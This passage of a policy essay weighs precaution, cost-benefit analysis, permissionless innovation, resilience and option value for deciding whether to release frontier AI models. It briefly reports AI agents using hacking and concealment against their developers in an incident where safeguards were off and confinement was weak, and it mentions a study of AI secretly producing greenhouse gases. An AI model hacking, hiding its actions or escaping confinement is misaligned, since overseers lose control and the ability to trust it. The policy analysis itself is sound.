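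He rejects the precautionary principle as a substitute for cost-benefit analysis, partly because he thinks, like Friedman, that officials' choices imply probabilities. A person can refuse to bet on a strange event, but an official who declines to regulate has still made a decision, and it will be wrong if disaster follows. He points out that psychological biases distort cautious rules of thumb as well as probability estimates, and that officials can correct an estimate as they learn more.

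Phillips-Robins also argues that limiting the principle to sufficiently likely threats, much as Gardiner did, leads back to cost-benefit analysis. The right minimum probability might differ between a nuclear accident and a laboratory leak. An official would need numbers to set the minimum, and could then use the same numbers to compare costs and benefits.

Maximin also gives no guidance when every policy leaves the worst case possible, as with the ten equally terrible catastrophes described earlier. Phillips-Robins gives the example of pandemic policy, where vaccines, better ventilation and laboratory inspections all reduce the danger but compete for the same money. An official dividing a budget among them needs to know how much protection each provides per dollar.

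This objection is stronger than the one about implied probabilities, which is open to Sunstein's reply to Friedman. Even a defender of precaution who thinks the probabilities are unknown has to decide how much to spend on ventilation.

OMB revised the circular in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, agencies had to use the new version for proposed rules from March 2024. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), an order instructing OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 one. OMB did so on February 12, and as of late June 2026 the White House list of OMB memoranda showed no further change to the circular.

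The change affects the value agencies assign to future protection. The 2003 version tells them to discount future benefits at both 3% and 7% a year. The 2023 version dropped the 7% rate and used 2% for the next several decades. At 2%, the benefit that Shulman and Thornley put at $646 billion would be worth about $1.04 trillion.

Cost-benefit analysis remains well established in the US federal government. In April 2026, the Department of Transportation adopted a rule requiring either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation of why none is warranted for its regulations, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). But an agency can change the result of an analysis by changing what it counts. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped assigning a dollar value to the health benefits of reducing air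 pollution while it looked for other methods, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency said its earlier figures had implied too much certainty. If officials leave out every uncertain benefit for that reason, they will assign no value to protection against rare catastrophes.

### Deciding without a precise probability

A regulator who restricts the model in the release example implies only that p is above 5.9%, and doesn't have to say whether it is 7% or 70%. In breakeven analysis, the analyst likewise works out how large a benefit or probability would have to be to justify a policy, then judges whether the true figure is likely to be above or below that point.

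Sunstein gives two examples in which the right decision is clear even though nobody can assign probabilities within the range of possible benefits. In one, a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worth adopting because even the lowest possible benefit exceeds the cost. In the other, a new technology, such as some use of AI, imposes costs of $500 million and brings benefits between $600 million and $500 billion. A ban would be a mistake because society gains even at the bottom of the range.

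The method fails when the range spans the breakeven point, as a range of 1% to 30% for p does in the release example. An analyst could treat every value in that range as equally likely, which gives an average of 15.5% and favours restriction, but Sunstein considers this assumption arbitrary without evidence. He accepts that breakeven analysis cannot help with pure Knightian uncertainty, for example if a technology has benefits of $900 million and a wide range of terrible harms with unknown probabilities.

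### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Even when analysts have a probability distribution, its extremes can cause problems. In a normal distribution, such as human height, extreme values are so rare that analysts can almost ignore them. In a fat-tailed distribution they are much more common. Phillips-Robins gives the example of US share prices, which rose by 50.3% in their best month between 1871 and 2021. If monthly changes had followed a normal distribution with the same average and spread, the largest rise would have been about 16%. The death tolls of pandemics and wars also have fat tails.

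The economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails could make cost-benefit analysis of climate change impossible. Scientists thought there was about a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by more than five degrees. But they couldn't tell from the data whether the distribution was normal, which would make warming of more than about six degrees very unlikely, or fat-tailed, which could put the chance of more than ten degrees above 1%.

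Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines a fat tail with the common economic assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. In the usual formulas, this value rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. If the probability of such low consumption falls more slowly than the harm grows, the expected loss is infinite. The analysis then implies that society should give up almost all its income to reduce the danger, and it can't distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

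Suppose, as a simplified case, that a technology could cause a loss of 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. Each worse outcome adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the total has no limit.

William Nordhaus, an economist who built some of the best-known models of climate policy, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of distribution can matter a great deal, but argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these conditions imply that people would pay almost anything to remove even the smallest chance of zero consumption, which is not how individuals or societies behave. If either condition fails, the expected loss can be finite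 and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can still be used.

Nordhaus seems right that an infinite loss is implausible. Phillips-Robins likewise treats human extinction as the limit, and notes that people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. But a limit doesn't make the calculation reliable, because the expected loss depends heavily on where the limit is set, and nobody knows how to set it. In the simplified case, the expected loss is about 48 if the largest possible loss is 1,024, and about 1,500 if it is roughly a million.

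The same problem affects the release example, where a single figure of −1,000 stands for everything that could go wrong. Suppose that in one in 100 cases where attackers gain the advantage, a general release would cause a loss of a million units instead of 1,000, and that restriction would prevent that loss. The average loss from a bad release would be 10,990, and the threshold for restriction would fall from 5.9% to about 0.5%. A cost-benefit analysis therefore has to include the worst cases, even if they make the result less precise.

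The opposite danger is that tiny probabilities of enormous harms will dominate every decision. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of destroying the Earth. Anyone who values human survival highly enough could use such a claim to stop almost any research. Phillips-Robins replies that officials should be more sceptical of a claim the more extraordinary it is, so the probability they assign may fall faster than the claimed harm rises. He would also require a convincing case in words for any policy whose benefits depend mainly on a very small chance of a very large effect.

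That requirement gives officials some protection against absurd results, but it also lets them dismiss an inconvenient risk. Cost-benefit analysis with Phillips-Robins's safeguards is less mechanical than its supporters sometimes suggest, but it still requires officials to state how likely they think a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, so that critics can challenge the figures.

### Regulation as signal detection

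Officials also have to decide how strong the evidence of danger must be before they act. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, approaches this question with signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding when to treat uncertain evidence as a warning. A regulator can mistakenly block a harmless technology or permit a harmful one. Demanding stronger evidence makes the first mistake less common and the second more common.

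The best standard of evidence depends on the cost of each mistake and on how likely harm seemed beforehand. The regulator should intervene when the evidence favours harm over safety by more than this ratio:

(1 − p)/p × (cost of wrongly blocking ÷ cost of wrongly permitting)

In the release example, these costs are 60 and 950. If p is 4%, the ratio is 24 × 60/950, or about 1.5. The decision-maker should restrict the model if a test result is more than 1.5 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. Without a test, the formula gives the familiar threshold of 5.9% for p.

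Kaivanto describes three possible responses as traffic lights. A red light means the regulator should intervene at once, because almost no result from current science would justify holding back. A green light means almost no result would justify intervening. In the amber range between them, the evidence could change the decision, and the regulator should wait and monitor.

The amber range is wider when scientists are better at telling harmful technologies from harmless ones. With the tolerance from Kaivanto's illustrations, the release example gets a green light for p below about 3.5% and a red light above about 10% if the tests are barely better than a coin toss. With much better tests, the amber range would run from about 0.004% to 99%. Poor tests are therefore a reason to decide now, because waiting for more results of the same quality would achieve little.

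The model can also show how weak precaution and a weak pro-innovation principle agree. Since 2013, a European industry group has promoted an "innovation principle", under which EU institutions should fully assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto interprets this as a demand to count the cost of wrongly blocking a technology. The weak precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration requires governments to consider serious harm before it is certain, which means counting the cost of wrongly permitting a technology. Neither principle places the burden of proof on one side or rules out trade-offs. A regulator who follows either properly will count both costs and reach the same decision.

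The stronger versions conflict because their supporters won't make such trade-offs. Someone who would prohibit a technology until its developer proves it harmless gives infinite weight to the possible harm, while someone who thinks speculative fears should never delay innovation gives infinite weight to the lost benefits.

The weak versions agree only under Kaivanto's reading of both principles, and two people who accept that reading can still disagree about the costs. If they also distrust the science enough to think the tests are worthless, the amber range disappears. Someone who puts p at 5% will then want to release the model, and someone who puts it at 7% will want to restrict it, whatever the tests show.

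Waiting also requires a reversible decision. Kaivanto therefore counts the loss of future choices as part of the harm of wrongly permitting a technology. Suppose p is 4% in the release example and the decision-maker could restrict the model for a year, find out for certain whether defenders can keep up, and then release it if they can. If the delay reduces the good outcome from 100 to 88, this plan is worth about 82 units, compared with 56 for immediate release. An open-weight release would rule out this plan. The plan's advantage shrinks if the decision-maker learns little from the year of restricted use.

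Regulatory sandboxes are one way to learn while limiting the damage. In a sandbox, a company tests a product on real users under supervision, on a small scale, usually for about six months. The UK's medicines regulator has run one for AI medical devices since 2024. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes can work for particular applications of general-purpose models, but not for the models themselves. A trial in hospitals may show whether a model gives good medical advice, but it won't reveal much about what the same model could do for someone planning a cyberattack.

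## The case for permitting first and building resilience

If a small supervised trial cannot show what a general-purpose model will do, a government can keep the model restricted until better tests exist, or it can let people use the model, watch what happens and focus on coping with whatever goes wrong. Supporters of the second approach argue that governments should allow a new technology unless someone shows that it does serious harm. They also argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in the places an attacker would have to get through. A person can accept either claim without the other, but they fit together well because permitting first is much safer in a society that can absorb its mistakes.

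### Who has to prove what

The philosopher Max More wrote the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle, after a 2004 summit held by the Extropy Institute, a group that promoted using technology to improve human beings. *The Proactionary Principle* starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. More argues that governments should consider restricting an activity only if its harm is both fairly likely and severe, and should count the benefits they would give up. They should give known threats priority over hypothetical ones and immediate threats priority over distant ones, but should also give irreversible harms priority over temporary ones. If a technology has mixed effects, More prefers compensation and repair to prohibition.

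Much of this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the burden of proof matters when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose again that experts put p in the release example between 1% and 30%. Restriction is better only if p is above 5.9%, and nobody can show that it is, so a government following More would release the model. The cautious procedure that Rush Stewart describes would restrict it on the same evidence. Compared with restricting the model, releasing it gains about 50 units if p is really 1% but loses 243 if p is really 30%. A default in favour of release is therefore no more neutral than the Wingspread statement's default against it.

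More also tells officials to give a harm less weight the more easily people could adapt to it. The release example shows why, because the contingency plan raised the threshold for restriction to about 13.9%. Under More's principle, a society that copes better with harm can therefore permit more technologies.

Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, defends a similar default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). He argues that governments should let people experiment with new technologies and deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He allows exceptions. Governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and he accepts that at least a light form of precaution may be right if a harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A checklist beside that passage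 adds that the harm should be highly probable.

That last condition, high probability, matters a great deal for frontier models. An engineered pandemic would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, and it might follow soon after a release, but few people would call it a highly probable result of releasing any one model. Regulators who insisted on high probability could not act on a 10% chance of a pandemic, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour restriction even with the payoffs in the release example. Without the condition, Thierer's exception comes fairly close to Gardiner's core precautionary principle, and the two would disagree about AI mainly over the facts.

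Thierer objects to precaution that governments impose. He thinks caution may be much wiser when individuals or businesses choose it for themselves, so a developer that decides to restrict its own model, as some did in 2026, is acting consistently with permissionless innovation.

*Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which Castro and McLaughlin wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, applies the argument to AI. In their version of the innovation principle, most innovations benefit society and carry modest, reversible risks, so governments should regulate only if markets, courts and existing laws are unlikely to be enough and the harm would be more than minor. They object to bans on particular uses, such as facial recognition by the police, to rules that make companies ask permission first,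 and to conditions such as a right to human review of automated decisions. They would instead hold the operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it does and scale penalties to the operator's negligence and the damage.

Castro and McLaughlin accept precaution for nuclear power, because mistakes there can be catastrophic. They disagree with supporters of restriction partly about whether AI belongs in the same category. In 2019 they were thinking mostly of delivery robots, self-driving cars and face recognition, and they dismissed Elon Musk's warnings about the end of civilisation as nonsense. A model that can find flaws in a power grid's software is a harder case for them. Operator liability also does little good in that case, because the operator is the attacker, who may live abroad or not care about penalties.

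The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) focuses on the form rules should take. The EU's AI Act sorts applications by expected risk and requires rigorous testing of the high-risk ones before sale. The paper argues that regulators developed this approach for older "big data" systems and that it suits large language models poorly. It prefers rules for specific applications to general ones. The regulator overseeing a medical chatbot, for example, would then at least know the setting in which people use it. But people planning cyberattacks do not seek approval, so such rules do more to prevent accidents than deliberate misuse. Advocates of permitting first must rely on the second claim, about where to put the defences, to address misuse.

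### Benefits nobody sees

The victims of a dangerous technology often know what hurt them, but people whom a blocked technology would have helped usually never find out, so they don't complain to the regulator. Econlib (2007), in a post about More's principle, calls this missed progress an opportunity cost, just as real as the losses people can see. More thinks widespread precaution in the past would have deprived people of chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

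Castro and McLaughlin give more specific cases. They cite research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of people who died of malnutrition in African countries that were slow to approve them. A 2013 law in Washington, D.C., requires a licensed driver in the front seat of an autonomous vehicle, which excludes some of the disabled people who would gain most from one. In a less serious case, laws on biometric data in Illinois and Texas led Google to withhold an app that matches users' faces with famous paintings.

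The release example assumes that a successful general release is worth 100 units. If it were worth 300, the threshold for restriction would rise from 5.9% to about 21%. Supporters of permission can say that any estimate of this value made before release is likely to be too low, because users will find applications that nobody predicted. This is plausible for a general-purpose model. But users may also find harmful applications that nobody predicted, so the argument does not establish whether the estimate is too low or too high.

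The favorable record of past inventions is good evidence about technologies whose worst outcomes are limited, such as delivery robots, but much weaker evidence about a technology whose rare failures could outweigh its many successes. Suppose defenders keep up in nine releases out of ten. The overwhelming majority of models would then be beneficial, in line with the innovation principle. Yet with the payoffs in the release example, releasing them all would lose an average of 10 units per model, while restricting them all would gain 31.

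### Learning by use

Max More recommends "learning by acting" as well as anticipating problems. Thierer argues that people become wise through experience, including mistakes, and that they have usually found ways to adapt to disruptive inventions. Collingridge also favoured trial and error, but he wanted the steps to be small and reversible. Releasing the weights of a frontier model is a large step, and the developer can't undo it.

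Software security is probably the best example of successful learning by use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. For years, automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program many unexpected inputs to see what breaks it, have found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, including attackers, but defenders had better access to their own systems, and the tools became a core part of their work. Even so, in the internet's early years, worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites.

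Society could learn those lessons because it survived the failures and repaired the damage. A first failure that killed millions of people would be a much worse way to learn. Wide use also doesn't automatically produce knowledge. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that little is known about how attackers actually use AI. They want governments to fund research on this and to monitor AI's uses and failures. They add that open-weight models can help outside researchers study risks, but that developers can more easily monitor how people use closed models. A government's choice between open and closed release therefore also affects the kind of evidence it will get.

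### Moving the defences downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" to mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies more than an uncontrollable superintelligence. They expect its economic effects to arrive slowly, because businesses must first build products and reorganise their work. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens largely agrees about jobs but thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. If so, AI could fall under the exception Thierer makes for inventions such as human cloning, which he wants treated with extra prudence for much the same reason.

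Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse, which does not depend on slow economic change, starts from the fact that a model often lacks the context to identify a harmful request. Someone planning to defraud a company's employees might gather details from social media, choose targets, write a persuasive email and use the passwords that victims give away. A model asked to help with the email receives a request much like one from a marketing department. Refusing all such requests to stop the fraudster would also deny help to many honest users. Spam filters, browser warnings and limits on what each account can do work against the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals deter casual offenders, but they would rely mainly on these downstream defences.

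They contrast this approach with nonproliferation, which limits how many people can obtain powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences and bans on open weights. They doubt that governments can enforce such limits for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and the techniques for building it are widely known. The cost of matching an existing model also falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and notes that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. In their 2026 reply, Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between frontier capabilities and publicly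 available ones at a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to control ever smaller developers and eventually restrict paid access to capable models too.

Restriction may also leave society with single points of failure. If safety depends on a few companies keeping their weights secret, one theft or one cheaper training method could end it. If thousands of products run on the same model, a flaw in that model exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their staff have the deep access that safety research needs.

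Suppose, with invented figures, that a restriction keeps a capability from attackers nine times out of ten, and that they cause a loss of 1,000 units the other time. The average loss is 100. Downstream defences that always stopped 90% of the damage would give the same average, and using both would reduce it to 10. The danger of a single point of failure is therefore a strong reason not to rely on restriction alone, but it is not in itself a reason to abandon restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restriction competes with other defences, because it draws attention away from them and can deprive defenders of the best tools. In that case, adding restriction might raise the average loss.

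Most of the resilience measures that *AI as Normal Technology* recommends would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. They include early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Encouraging open models is riskier because, as the essay acknowledges, it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. The essay recommends pursuing measures of this kind cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

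Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, so they don't base this choice on expected value. They appeal partly to legitimacy instead, arguing that a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the belief that a powerful model is safe enough to release is also controversial, and people who reject it will still bear the consequences if it is wrong.

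### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a more systematic account of downstream defence. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restricting a model affects the first two stages. Adaptation, as they define it, takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the damage at the other three. Society can avoid dangerous uses by making them harder or more costly to attempt, defend against the uses that still occur, and remedy the harm when defence fails.

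Criminals could, for example, use a model to find flaws in hospital software and then shut down the hospitals' computers. Governments could help to avoid such attacks by agreeing to prosecute criminals across borders and by getting better at detecting intruders early. Defenders could scan the software with their own model to find the flaws first, and the supplier could then write a patch for the hospitals to install. If an attack succeeded, measures such as backup systems and rehearsed repair plans could help remedy the harm by keeping patients alive and restoring the service.

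Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, half of them succeed, and each successful attack closes a hospital for ten days. Hospitals then lose 500 days a year. If better policing cuts the attempts to 70, patching cuts the success rate to 20%, and backups cut each closure to four days, hospitals lose only 56 days. Together the three measures remove 89% of the damage, although none removes more than 60% on its own. The real gain would probably be smaller, because attackers would turn to hospitals that had not installed the patches.

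Screening orders for synthetic DNA works at the avoidance stage. Someone who wants to build a virus may get instructions from a model, but still needs genetic material, equipment and practical skill. Suppliers who check orders for dangerous sequences can stop a customer equally well whether the method came from a model or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such screening because it does not require controls on AI. It does restrict access to DNA, and it works best while attackers have to buy from suppliers who screen. It would not stop anyone using the scientist's discovery in Douglas's example, which let people make viruses on old benchtop machines. In biology, downstream defence partly means controlling materials instead of the model, which may well be easier.

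Bernardi and colleagues present building resilience as a complement to limits on models. They also recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually, to give society more time to adapt. Their framework therefore supports building resilience but not releasing models to everyone immediately.

### Catastrophe without extinction

A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, defends technological progress. Its title refers to slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI but have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims. The essay accepts that governments, criminals and others can use AI to do terrible damage, and that software need not be conscious or even autonomous to be dangerous. It rejects human extinction as the standard for judging AI safety.

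Their main example is a 2025 RAND study of how AI might cause extinction. According to the essay, the study ruled out nuclear war only because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. The study found extinction through potent greenhouse gases plausible, since an AI might be able to make them in secret. In the essay, they ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not also make more warheads. A standard that excludes nuclear war but includes a less familiar threat like secretly made greenhouse gases seems a poor guide to policy.

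The Breakthrough essay also plays down recent alarms about AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. It argues that OpenAI's agents used hacking and concealment in the Hugging Face incident because training had rewarded such tactics. OpenAI had also switched off its standard safeguards and confined the agents poorly. The essay finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. Even if that is right, it is only limited reassurance about open-weight models, because small teams can cheaply remove many safeguards once they have a model's weights, as Bernardi and colleagues point out.

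Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that once extinction is counted among the risks, almost any sacrifice to avoid it seems tolerable. It praises the Manhattan Project scientists, who worried in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it could not before testing a bomb. But this precedent doesn't support permitting first, because the scientists looked for evidence of safety before they acted, and nobody asked the sceptics to prove that the atmosphere would burn.

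Setting extinction aside weakens the case for the most drastic measures, such as a permanent halt to AI development. It affects the choice in the release example less, because a loss of 1,000 units could stand for a bad pandemic or a long power grid failure. People who accept that AI could contribute to such disasters still have to decide whether to restrict a particular model.

### Permanent harm and slow defences

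Trial and error fails if the first error is permanent. More and Thierer both make some allowance for irreversible harm, and Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that a risk left unchecked even briefly might do lasting damage. None of the remedies in their framework would reverse deaths from a pandemic.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that restriction does not remove this danger. If other developers will reach the same capability within months, society will face the attack anyway, and will be worse prepared if it has spent those months relying on the restriction. This is a good argument against complacency, but it counts against a temporary restriction only if defenders can do little with the extra time, which depends on how quickly they can act. If a restriction delays attackers by six months and defenders need eight months to prepare, the period of danger falls from eight months to two. If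 defenders need five years, it falls only from 60 months to 54.

Slow defences are the more serious difficulty, because supporters of resilience supply much of the evidence for it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. A hospital can't defend itself as quickly, because it has to find the money, train its staff and replace old equipment. The delays that make AI look like a normal technology in the economy may therefore hold back defenders much more than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and they call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

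Defenders have some advantages, since they can examine their own systems from the inside and developers can give them the newest models first. Narayanan and Kapoor think that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that even restricted access might help in the short run. They would respond to government failure by improving ordinary policymaking, since a government that cannot fund hospital security is unlikely to run a strict licensing system well. But a licensing system needs one competent agency, while resilience needs thousands of organisations to do their part. A country with a weak government may therefore find licensing easier, even if resilience would protect it better.

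### Who bears the cost

A release often benefits some people while putting others at risk. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, make this point about fossil fuels. Companies profit from acting early without bearing the full burden of the pollution, while people who depend on the local water have reason to wait for more certainty. How much evidence people want before acting therefore probably depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Similarly, a developer and its customers might receive most of the 100 units gained from a successful release, while people who never used the model might bear most of the 1,000 lost in a bad one.

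Supporters of permitting first usually propose liability and compensation for any harm that results. More prefers the common law, which holds people liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to the foreseeable risk. Castro and McLaughlin would penalise the operator, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest schemes that spread the costs of a cyberattack. These measures would help after a moderate loss that someone can pay for, but much less if the victims are dead or the attacker has no money. Castro and McLaughlin's rule would also exempt the developer from liability, even though the developer may be the only party able to pay.

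Resilience also costs money. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, because those companies are not directly responsible for what criminals do. But hospitals, utilities and taxpayers will then mostly have to pay for the patches, backup systems and extra security staff. If a hospital spends an extra $200,000 a year on security because a model was released, that money is part of the cost of the release, even if no attack on the hospital ever succeeds. Governments could recover some of it from the developers. *AI as Normal Technology* suggests taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and a similar tax could pay for hospital security.

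## The case for preparing now and restricting on evidence

A government that taxes AI companies to pay for hospital security is preparing for the results of releases it has already allowed. It can also spend money earlier to find out which models are dangerous, and restrict only those. Supporters of this approach want governments and companies to develop the tests, expertise and legal powers that strict rules would need, but to impose the rules only when there is evidence that a model is dangerous. The approach depends on that evidence arriving in time and being clear enough to act on.

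### Paying to keep a choice open

Sunstein, who would use maximin only in rare cases, has also proposed an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle with a wider scope. Under it, when a loss might be irreversible and regulators expect to learn more about it, they should be willing to pay something now to keep their choices open. Economists call the amount worth paying the option value. The term comes from finance, where an investor can pay a small fee for the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. A society that leaves an ancient forest standing keeps a similar option, because it can still cut the forest down later but couldn't get it back once it was cut.

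In the release example with p at 4%, release has the higher expected value, at 56 units. Suppose a test that takes 5 units to run always detects when attackers would gain the advantage and never raises a false alarm. The decision-maker would release the model in 96% of cases and restrict it in the other 4%, so the expected value would be 0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 50 − 5, or 89 units.

A test that detects only half of the dangerous cases is still worth running, since it gives an expected value of 70. In general, a test that detects a share d of them gives an expected value of 51 + 38d, so it is not worth running if d is below about 13%. Each false alarm also loses 60 units by restricting a model that was safe to release. The test that detects every dangerous case would stop being worthwhile if it also flagged more than about 57% of the safe ones, and the limit for the test that detects half is about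 24%. None of these tests is worth running once a developer has published the model's weights, because the result can no longer change the decision.

Option value can also justify preparing for something that will probably never happen. Suppose there is only a one in five chance that the government will ever face this choice about a model, and the government has to pay for the perfect test in advance. The test would be worth 38 units if needed, so its expected benefit is 7.6 units, which is still more than it costs.

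Precautions can also cause irreversible losses, as Sunstein acknowledges, so the argument supports measures that require few resources and leave both release and restriction possible. Collingridge similarly favoured technologies that people can correct.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, base a whole strategy for governing AI on keeping such choices open. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and their argument rests on four assumptions:

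1. Within ten years, there is a real possibility of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A dual-use technology that matters so much to national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
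4. Governments will need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

They don't defend the first assumption, and they accept that their measures would be mostly redundant if progress in AI levelled off. The fourth assumption is the main reason for acting early. If a government needs three years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, and clear evidence of danger appears one year before the harm, a government that starts on the day of the evidence will be ready two years after the harm.

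Winter and Bullock disagree with Thierer about what follows from the record of regulation. They accept that governments have often regulated new technologies badly, and that excessive rules for nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But they point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to the military, governments will regulate it anyway, and an unprepared government is more likely to do so harshly or incompetently. Thierer could reply that his exception for catastrophic harm already covers such weapons. The remaining disagreement is about whether governments should start preparing before that exception applies.

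Like Sunstein, they reject strict precaution because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. Restrictions in democracies might not lower the overall risk if authoritarian states continued the research, and a powerful AI system might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also doubt that regulators can predict technology well enough to write detailed rules in advance. Their example is a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete soon after Congress passed it. Rules are also hard to remove once an agency is enforcing them. These arguments against detailed rules are reasonable, but they are weaker against a temporary restriction on one model, because a government can lift that more easily than it can repeal a licensing system.

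Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose aim to give governments better information. Companies would publish their safety policies and confidentially report more sensitive details, such as internal test results, to a government agency. Employees could report serious dangers without fear of dismissal, even if the company had broken no law. Winter and Bullock illustrate the gap in current whistleblower protection with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws. Releasing a model like it to the public without warning would probably have been legal. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers, protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks.

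Winter and Bullock also want governments to hire more people who can interpret this information. The UK's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but they consider even the British figure far too low. They suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

Laws should also be easy to update. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. An agency could have changed the cutoff fairly quickly, but the bill would have required the legislature to pass a new law. For the same reason, Winter and Bullock opposed a 2025 proposal to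 stop US states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Congress would have blocked state regulation without putting anything in its place.

### How large the burdens would be

Winter and Bullock say that their measures would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. This is plausible for reporting. They estimate that a rule the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send the Bureau of Industry and Security one email every few months. The companies would also have needed test results to report, but the leading developers already run such tests.

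The claim is less convincing for the rest of the programme. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are somewhat more burdensome, since an independent auditor has to see trade secrets and check whether a company's safety plan is adequate. Testing can also delay a release. In the earlier example, waiting a year to learn more reduced the good outcome from 100 units to 88. That is a loss of about one unit a month, which is small beside the 38 units that perfect information is worth, but a six-month delay would lose more units than the test itself.

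Security could be the largest expense. Winter and Bullock call for voluntary standards for protecting model weights, but they would make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts, so a company that depends on those contracts would have little choice. The standards might also be very demanding. In a post on its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) cites RAND's judgement that protection against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

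So the burdens would be small for the measures that governments could adopt first, and larger for audits and strong security. The proposal can still be worthwhile, because the power to stop a disastrous release can justify a modest burden. But governments can't entirely avoid the trade-off between safety and innovation.

The argument about public money is weaker. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on keeping their options open, because even a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on such an important transition would justify the cost many times over. But that depends on the size of the impact, which could be tiny. A government that spends a billion dollars on AI evaluators can't spend the same money on backup systems for hospitals, so it would still have to compare what each measure achieves.

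### What governments might do with the power

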